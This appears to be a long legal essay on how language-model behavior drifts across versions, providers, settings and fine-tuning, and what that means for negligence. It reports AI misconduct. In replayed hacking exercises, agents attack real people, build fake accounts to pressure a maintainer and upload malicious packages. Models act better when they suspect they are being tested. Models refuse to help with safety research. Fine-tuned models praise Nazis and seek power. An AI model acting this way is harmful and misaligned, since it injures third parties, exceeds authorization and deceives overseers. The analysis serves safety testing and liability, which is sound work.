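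Moral judgments may be fairly stable too. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles within and across models. M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) tracks changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, objects that Naser and several other researchers who track deployed models don't say how small a change their methods could detect. This matters most for findings of stability, because finding no change means little if the method couldn't have detected one.

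### Replaying an attack on newer models

Opinion polls and multiple-choice tests are very different from the conduct that leads to lawsuits, but an incident in July 2026 let researchers compare versions on behavior much closer to it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

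Little in the model's overall record suggested this. Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behavior to be roughly comparable to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and better than that of all other previous Claude models. The assessment did mention that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at the institute. An AI agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements and clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while a simulator with no internet access supplied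 the responses to its actions. Separately, they asked the model what it thought about attacking the maintainer.

With about four edits, Mythos 5's output began to describe an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. The model still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section explicitly prohibiting attacks, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

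Most of the other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models often went ahead with attacks that they said, if asked, would hurt real people. Opus 5.5, a later Claude model, was the exception, and the researchers had no attacks by it to analyze.

Anthropic found a similar improvement when it recreated a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts at the recreated exercise, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

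These are large improvements, but it isn't clear what caused them. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), and that models which reason this way generally don't attack. They think this may explain part of the improvement. If so, the model may not behave as well when it doesn't suspect a test. The institute's researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic is similarly wary of using its own figures to predict how its newer models would act in the real world, because those models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the recreated exercise.

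### Faults that survive an update

The replay also suggests that some dispositions persist from one release to the next. Anthropic traced its own incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The incidents involved early or finished versions of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an unreleased research model. The company had already described milder forms of both faults in documents about earlier models. It concluded that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of failure.

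Biased reasoning has generally become rarer since the Claude 4 series, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates on a new test for it. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training was responsible. The improvement wasn't steady, though. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had wrongly assumed was part of its exercise, but it became much less likely to do so when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5, a later and more capable model, did worse on this point. In a separate incident, it barely changed its behavior until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous.

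Souly, Kirk and colleagues give a milder example in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 both frequently refused to engage with the research. This shared quirk is weak evidence that behavior persists between versions, since two models from the same series probably had similar training.

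Foreseeability depends on the type of harm, so persistence like this matters more to it than a change in the rate. A developer that has published accounts of recklessness in several of its models could hardly call recklessness in the next one unforeseeable, even if the new model was reckless in different situations.

### Which changes would matter in court?

The largest changes, often of tens of percentage points, were in whether a model answers, how it presents an answer, and how readily an agent does something it shouldn't to finish its task. Political leanings changed least and are also the least likely to injure anyone. The changes had no general direction. GPT-4 became more cautious, while GPT-3.5 became slightly less so. Mythos 5 did worse than some earlier Claude models, but newer ones attacked less often. The small open models got worse almost as often as they got better.

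Changes of this size can make a precaution unnecessary, or make its absence negligent, even if the company using the model does nothing differently. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example expected 20 incidents a year at $50,000 each, so a $200,000 filter that stopped three quarters of them was clearly worth buying. Suppose an update cut dangerous answers as sharply as GPT-4's answers to sensitive questions fell in 2023, from 21% to 5%. The chain would then expect about five incidents a year, the filter would prevent less than $190,000 of harm, and Hand's formula would no longer require it. If the rate instead rose fourfold, as GPT-3.5's did, the filter would prevent $3 million of harm a year, and leaving it out would be very hard to defend. A real company could not simply apply these ratios, because a benchmark score isn't a probability of injury.

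A change can also be legally important while looking trivial on a benchmark. Kaplan describes a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks how anyone would know whether the difference was real. On a test of 200 questions, bad answers would rise from about one to about two, which could easily be chance. Over the pharmacy chain's two million conversations a year, they would rise from 8,000 to 18,000.

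## Does behavior hold steady under one version name?

The pharmacy chain could try to avoid drift by requesting one fixed version of its model and never updating it, but the chatbot would still give different answers on different days. Some of that variation comes from chance, some from how customers phrase their questions and what else is in the conversation, and some from changes the provider makes without telling anyone. A court should treat these causes differently because two answers that differ by chance come from the same system, while answers given before and after a hidden change may not.

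In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five consumer chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Each chatbot answered twice a day for 30 days. Two scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, even though the prompts were identical. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev listed the actions in a new order each day. After that, the gap grew slowly, except where a provider had changed its service. The judgments were fairly robust overall, and two runs of the same Claude model on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad less than 1% of the time.

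### The same question asked twice

Most chatbots run at a temperature above zero, so they choose each word partly at random. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave the same prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a different text.

Answers to the same question varied even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token and so should give the same answer every time. The number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, or about seven texts in 30 runs, and 9% for Llama. A model that never varied would score 3% to 5%, because its one text counts as distinct. Nicholson counted any difference in wording, so many of these texts may have meant the same thing.

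The cause is often rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair is added first. A provider's servers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the calculations. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces much of the variation to changing batch sizes. The rounding usually makes no difference, but if two possible next words have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. The quality of the advice a customer gets could therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

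This makes it hard to interpret a rerun. Suppose the March chatbot gives the dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 questions about warfarin and ibuprofen. An expert who asks it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and seeing none wouldn't show that the chatbot was safe. The rerun hardly matters if the court is judging the output, because the transcript already shows what the customer read. But to judge the company's care, the court needs to know how often the chatbot gave that answer, and neither the transcript nor 100 reruns can establish that.

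### Wording and context

A model calculates each token from all the text it has received, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. Details that a person would ignore can therefore change its answer.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) examined this on a large scale in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), using a testing framework called PERSIST. They gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models and collected more than two million responses. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 71 statements, such as "Is a reliable worker", applied to them. The researchers set the temperature to zero and asked about one statement at a time, leaving the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They repeated the questionnaires in 250 random orders.

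Reordering the questions caused large shifts in some models' measured personalities, but only when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. For comparison, a model that gives a statement a rating of 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time has a standard deviation of 0.3.

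Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. That seems too strong a conclusion from variation of this size, especially as they didn't test people with the same reshuffling. They also found that paraphrasing the statements made the larger models' answers even more variable, though they tested only four models of that size. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation too. They think a model produces different justifications on different runs, which lead it to different ratings.

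Such questionnaires may not predict anything a court would care about. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behavior in tasks. Depending on the trait, behavior matched the expected pattern in 45% to 62% of cases, which is not much better than chance. Tosato and colleagues cite other studies in which models' descriptions of themselves did correlate with their behavior, so the question isn't settled. But in the replayed hacking incident, Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking even when its answers described the attack as harmful. American courts are wary of similar evidence about people, and the federal rules generally don't let a party use someone's character to prove how that person acted on a particular occasion. PERSIST is more useful as a warning about testing, because a company that always asks its questions in the same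 order may get a misleadingly steady result.

Moral judgments are somewhat closer to conduct. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, irrelevant stories before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the right action. Most of this drop came from adding any story at all, since no model did more than about 9 points worse with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones.

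Three of the four models tested with these stories had only three or four billion parameters, so leading chatbots may be harder to distract from an obvious answer. The fourth was GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. On dilemmas where neither choice was clearly right, the stories shifted every model's probabilities, including GPT-4.1's, by at least 10 points on average.

Conversation length also matters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who was open to conspiracy theories and delusions. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's recommendations peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A company that tested only the first five turns would have thought GPT-4o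 was better at recommending help.

The reasonable-person standard already takes circumstances into account, including what a customer says. A driver can't control the rain but has to expect it. Likewise, the pharmacy chain should expect customers to mention their dog, their back and the weather before asking about ibuprofen, and should test the chatbot on messages like that. It would be much harder to blame the chain if the customer never mentioned warfarin.

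### Hidden changes by the provider

A provider can change how a model behaves by pointing an alias at new weights, editing the system prompt, rounding the weights more coarsely or moving to different hardware. Leshin and colleagues built a tool called Stability Monitor to detect such changes from the outside. It takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint, the address to which a customer's software sends its requests. Each fingerprint uses 800 short requests, which repeat a fixed set of prompts several times each. The tool turns every answer into a list of numbers, so that it can measure the distance between any two answers. For each prompt, it then compares the old answers with the new ones using a statistic called energy distance:

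*Energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old answer and a new one) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)*

The two subtractions allow for ordinary variation. If nothing has changed, an old answer is about as far from a new answer as from another old one, and the result is close to zero. The tool adds up the results for all the prompts. To check whether the total could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers into two random groups and recalculates the total. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the endpoint has probably changed. The tool takes a new fingerprint every few hours and reports a change when it has accumulated enough evidence.

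Leshin and colleagues first tried the tool on models they ran themselves, changing one thing at a time. The tool needed one fingerprint to detect a different model family, a newer version, new serving software or coarser rounding, but 18 to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

They then monitored several companies that hosted the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a report of a change. In December, the tool reported a change at a third company, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

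A report of this kind shows that the answers changed, but not that they got worse, since the change could be a harmless difference in phrasing. A fixed set of short prompts could also miss a change that affected only advice about blood thinners.

Vasilyev found three changes during the 30 days that users would have had trouble noticing:

- On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date than usual when asked how recent its training data was. Its comments were also about 16% longer on those days. Anthropic may have been running a different model or configuration under the same name.
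- On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new service. The main visible sign was a renamed option, but the comments became three to four times as long and the chatbot's stated confidence fell by about one point out of five.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 hadn't changed, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

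Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change under one alias, gpt-5-chat-latest. They tested it in early October 2025 with the same 14 opening messages that an existing benchmark had used in mid-August, then compared the results. In August, harmful behavior, such as flattering the user or reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful behavior, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. By October the balance had reversed. These scores came from an AI grader that applied the same criteria both times. Human graders also found more helpful than harmful behavior in October, but by a smaller margin, about 2.6 to one. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between the two dates, so a difference in testing methods probably doesn't explain the reversal.

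An update that OpenAI made on 3 October probably explains the change. It was meant to make ChatGPT's default model respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI's documentation says that the alias points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the old and new versions. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93%. Kirgis and colleagues describe the version as unchanged, but only its name stayed the same. The alias worked as intended, and a company that relied on it got a very different model several weeks before OpenAI published the comparison.

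### Opposite results from a dated version

A model's behavior can apparently change even under a dated version name, which is supposed to prevent such surprises. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) got very different results from the endpoint gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May and June 2026. GPT-4o judged another model's answers, and the experiment gradually shifted that model toward the styles GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how much the preferences formed on one kind of task affected those formed later on another. In May the effect was strong in all eight runs, averaging 1.18 on a measure where anything above about 0.5 is substantial. In June it was exactly zero in all eight. Liu checked that the procedure and the endpoint's name were the same, and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation.

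Another plausible explanation is that Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, api2d, which could have changed something even if OpenAI didn't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed a fingerprint test of whether they were running the advertised model. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. This doesn't prove that Liu's reseller substituted another model, but a buyer can't rule it out from the name alone.

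Eight results of exactly zero also look more like a technical fault than a change in GPT-4o's preferences. If the program couldn't read GPT-4o's verdicts, for instance, it would never have adjusted the other model's style, and the effect would have been zero every time. Liu had already excluded a different GPT-4o result as a data artifact, one with zeros for both preference and accuracy.

On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment again with the same dated version through a different intermediary, and the strong effect returned in every run. If OpenAI had permanently changed the model between May and June, the effect should have stayed at zero. The results are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed a dated version, but they show that a company buying through an intermediary may not know what it is getting.

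### New instructions for the same model

Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, show how much a change of instructions can alter a chatbot's behavior. Early on 14 May 2025, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reported xAI's statement that the change had bypassed its normal review process.

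On 7 July, an update accidentally restored some of Grok's old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines, which told Grok to be willing to offend people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts that it should have challenged or refused to answer.

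The May incident is the clearer example, because Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the July incident, so the instructions may not have been the only recent change. After the July incident, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behavior through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The same three lines might have done little harm in a model with different training. Both xAI's explanation and Musk's could be true, because instructions can bring out a tendency the model acquired in training.

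Either way, xAI could hardly argue that the general danger was unforeseeable by July. It had blamed its staff for a similar problem in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial...* (2025). Checking a few lines of text before they reach millions of people also takes little effort, so Hand's formula would usually require it.

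### What counts as "the system"?

A court judging "Grok" or "ChatGPT-5" would first have to decide what the name covers. Identifying the right model isn't enough, because its behavior can also depend on how people reach it. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, as it did in the ChatGPT app. In the app, it recommended outside help about 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app did slightly worse. OpenAI presents the API models as a way to test what people use in ChatGPT, but the app may have its own instructions, filters and rules for switching between models. An expert who tests a model through the API may therefore not be testing the product that the injured person used.

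For legal purposes, "the system" should therefore mean everything the companies supplied at the time of the incident. That includes the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort, tools, filters, serving software and any automatic switching between models. The customer's messages are part of the circumstances, and a fair test has to reproduce them too.

Taken literally, this definition would be unworkable because batch sizes change from moment to moment. Hardly any two customers would be using the same system, and a company could dismiss every earlier failure as coming from a different one. A court could avoid this by ignoring any change that affects the relevant behavior no more than the normal variation in an unchanged system. Under that test, three lines of text that led a chatbot to praise Hitler would create a new system, but new hardware that left dangerous advice just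 as common would not.

That test can be applied only if someone has measured the ordinary variation, and the facts it requires may be split between companies. The pharmacy chain knows its system prompt and can keep a record of the conversation, but perhaps only the provider knows which weights and software produced the answer.

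## What does fine-tuning do to a model's dispositions?

A company that builds on someone else's model can also change the weights itself by fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a model on its old customer emails to teach it the house style could unintentionally change more than the model's writing style.

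"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model after fine-tuning them on public collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. The models were given 330 instructions that broke the developers' usage policies, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on one of the collections, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Adding 500 examples of safe behavior to the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

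Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for and that the answers didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

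The fine-tuned model still behaved normally most of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

### Why narrow training spreads

Much the same weights produce all of a model's answers, from code to conversation, so training that changes one kind of answer can easily change others. This explains why fine-tuning has side effects, but not why training on insecure code should lead a model to praise Nazis.

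Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about two million features, and checked which ones became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature with the strongest influence on misbehavior was one they call a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. The training may therefore have strengthened a character that the model could already imitate.

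Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had this effect, while fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the training data is more likely to miss the subtle ones.

Training on harmless data probably weakens refusals in another way. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training on something like math tutoring may not at first change the parts of a model that matter for safety, but that the path of training then bends toward them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds that such training preserves the model's internal representation of danger but breaks the connection between that representation and a refusal.

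### Models that resist

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and both were very large, with more than 200 billion parameters each. Three more became misaligned in one run. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned.

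One recommendation is to stop fine-tuning early, before misalignment appears. Models trained on insecure code had learned 93% of the task on average by that point. Stopping early worked much less well with medical advice, where misalignment appeared before any model had learned 90% of the task.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and scored the damage from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behavior). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and Qwen may have resisted only because the fine-tuning method didn't reach most of one pathway in its unusual architecture. Even so, a company can't assume that its model will resist because another one did.

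It is also unclear how easily more training can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared after controlling for answer length. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that training three GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions raised their average harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining them on the correct answers lowered it only to 0.43.

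An attempted fix can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to format them as code. Safety tests on a fine-tuned model should therefore include questions that resemble the training data.

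### Kaplan's experiment with mixed training data

A company's training data is more likely to be partly wrong than entirely wrong. Kaplan measured how much bad data it takes to change two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B has an optional reasoning mode, in which it works through a question before answering, while Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly.

Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. In one set, all the answers were correct. In the others, Kaplan replaced between 1% and 100% of the answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then compared each model, question by question, with the one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

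The main test used 30 non-medical questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take opportunities to gain more resources, access or independence than its task required. Another AI model classified the answers, and only declining the opportunity counted as aligned.

The table shows the results for Qwen. The self-interest columns give the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers compared with the model trained only on correct advice. The medical columns give the share of harmful answers to up to 240 new medical questions.

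| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers fell by 1.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. With reasoning off, the same model did 30.4 points worse. Llama, which has no reasoning mode, fell by 18.6 points when trained on 75% harmful answers and by 30.6 points when trained on 100%.

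The training had evidently changed Qwen all along, and reasoning had kept most of the change out of its answers. The model's internal activity supports this. At 75% harmful data, a measure related to power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its level at 100% harmful data.

In a separate run, even reasoning capped at 256 tokens, a few sentences' worth, reduced Qwen's fall at 75% from 20.9 points to 4.7. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model didn't seem to be hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which included no examples of reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again.

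### How precise were the measurements?

Kaplan checked the test by having each model answer every question twice, so any difference between the two rounds had to be noise. On the self-interest questions, the rounds differed by 0.6 points on average across 40 configurations, and by about 3 points in a typical case. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which matches the expected rate of about one in 20.

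The smallest change the test could detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. A better classifier would hardly have helped, since most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. More questions would have helped, but detecting smaller changes requires steeply more of them.

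These figures also limit how much damage the reassuring result at 75% could have missed. With reasoning on, self-interest probably changed by no more than 2.9 points, or 4.3 points in a second training run, but the models ran on different servers, which could shift the results by up to about 3 points. Kaplan also discarded any reply in which the model ran out of space while reasoning, and asked again. This probably understated the change, because the longest reasoning seemed to be the most affected.

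It's harder to say how far the results apply to other models. Both of Kaplan's models are small, most of the mixtures had only one training run, and the study didn't test closed models or updates by a provider. Kaplan chose to focus on self-interest after it changed clearly in a preliminary run and the overall score did not, so its 30.4-point fall isn't typical of every disposition. Willingness to be stopped or modified fell by only 10.1 points under the same conditions.

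### What correct advice left unchanged

Fine-tuning on correct medical advice had little effect on self-interest. Compared with the original model, Qwen scored 1.1 points higher with reasoning on, which is within the noise. With reasoning off it scored 5 points higher, but half of that gain disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Llama scored 2.2 points lower, though its answers varied so much that the true fall could have been as large as 8.6 points. Fine-tuning on prudent financial advice didn't noticeably change self-interest either.

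Refusals were less stable. After Llama was trained on correct advice alone, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the test used only 35 requests, but the drops are large and consistent with what Qi and colleagues found three years earlier. A company whose training data contained no errors would still need to check whether its model refuses what it should.

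### A clinic, a contractor and a cheaper setting

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions between appointments. It hires a contractor, who takes a model that has passed its developer's safety tests and fine-tunes it on 6,000 medical answers from a data supplier. A quarter of those answers are subtly wrong. The contractor tests the chatbot on 240 medical questions with its reasoning turned on, finds no harmful answers, and delivers it.

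Six months later the clinic complains about the running costs, so the contractor turns reasoning off. The chatbot then tells a woman who has taken prednisone, a steroid, every day for a year that she can stop immediately. Stopping suddenly after that long can be life-threatening, and she ends up in intensive care.

If the chatbot behaves like Kaplan's Qwen, the change of setting raised its rate of harmful medical answers from roughly zero to 8%. The system changed while keeping the same weights, so the contractor's original test is weak evidence that the chatbot she used was safe.

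**The contractor** is in the worst position. Dangerous medical advice was as foreseeable here as in the pharmacy example. The contractor could have asked the same 240 questions again with reasoning turned off, a small burden compared with the harm at stake. A doctor could also have checked some of the training answers. A random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though the doctor would still have to spot it.

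A general safety test would have been a poor substitute, because at 25% harmful data Qwen fell 4.7 points on self-interest, a change small enough to be noise, even though its medical answers had clearly become worse. If the contractor had doubts about the supplier, it could have followed Kaplan's advice to fine-tune the model twice, with and without the doubtful data, and test both versions with reasoning on and off.

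A contractor who tested only with reasoning on in 2025 could be excused on the grounds that nobody knew reasoning could hide the damage until Kaplan's study came out in October 2026. That is a much weaker excuse for changing a setting later without testing again, because nobody needs a study to suspect that a model might answer differently when it stops working through the question first.

Dangerous advice on another subject, such as rewiring a house, is also partly predictable, though the contractor might have a better argument there. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice and found that the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic closely tracked the rate on other topics. When they predicted results for a model left out of the calculation, the rate on the training topic typically accounted for about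 two thirds of the variation on other topics. A contractor who knew how often the chatbot gave bad medical advice could have roughly estimated how often it would give bad advice about home repairs.

The clinic can't inspect the weights, but it can recognize bad medical advice better than the contractor can. It could have asked which settings the contractor had tested and insisted on hearing about any changes. If one of its doctors had read 50 answers after the switch, the chance that at least one was harmful would have been about 98%. A court would probably expect more of these checks if the clinic knew about the switch. If the clinic asked for a cheaper chatbot and was told how the contractor would provide it, the clinic should have asked whether the answers would get worse.

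Since 2023, the developer could have foreseen that fine-tuning might weaken its safeguards, but not that this contractor would use bad data. Before release, it could have tested the model with reasoning off, fine-tuned a copy on harmful advice to see how easily it changed, and warned customers about the results. It probably couldn't have made the model immune to the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to prevent it by changing the selection of the original training data. Models trained on each of the four selections still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

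Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may break the causal link between the developer and a harm that the original model could not have caused. That seems right for the clinic's chatbot if the contractor trained it on its own computers. The developer's position is weaker if it sold fine-tuning as a service, because it could have screened the data and tested the model before handing it over. Statutes on modified systems may divide responsibility differently, but in negligence the contractor seems the natural first defendant, since it controlled both the training data and the switch.

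## What can regression testing show before release?

The contractor in the clinic example could have caught the problem by asking the same 240 questions again after turning reasoning off. Regression testing makes this check routine. The tester runs a fixed set of tests on the old and new versions and looks for behavior that has become worse.

### How a regression test works

Suppose the pharmacy chain is about to replace the March version of its chatbot with the April version. Before seeing any test results, it writes down how much worse the new version is allowed to be. It might accept slightly clumsier answers about opening hours, but no dangerous answers about blood thinners. If it set these limits after seeing the results, it could easily talk itself into accepting them.

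The chain then collects its test cases. These should include every failure that has already hurt someone, such as the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, and most should stay the same between updates so that the results are comparable. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for weighing a deployed AI system's value against its costs and risks, recommends adding fresh cases at each update. An unchanged set gradually becomes less informative because developers correct the particular answers that keep failing and the questions may leak into training data. If the April version does better on the old cases but worse on the new ones, the old cases probably overstate how much the chatbot has improved.

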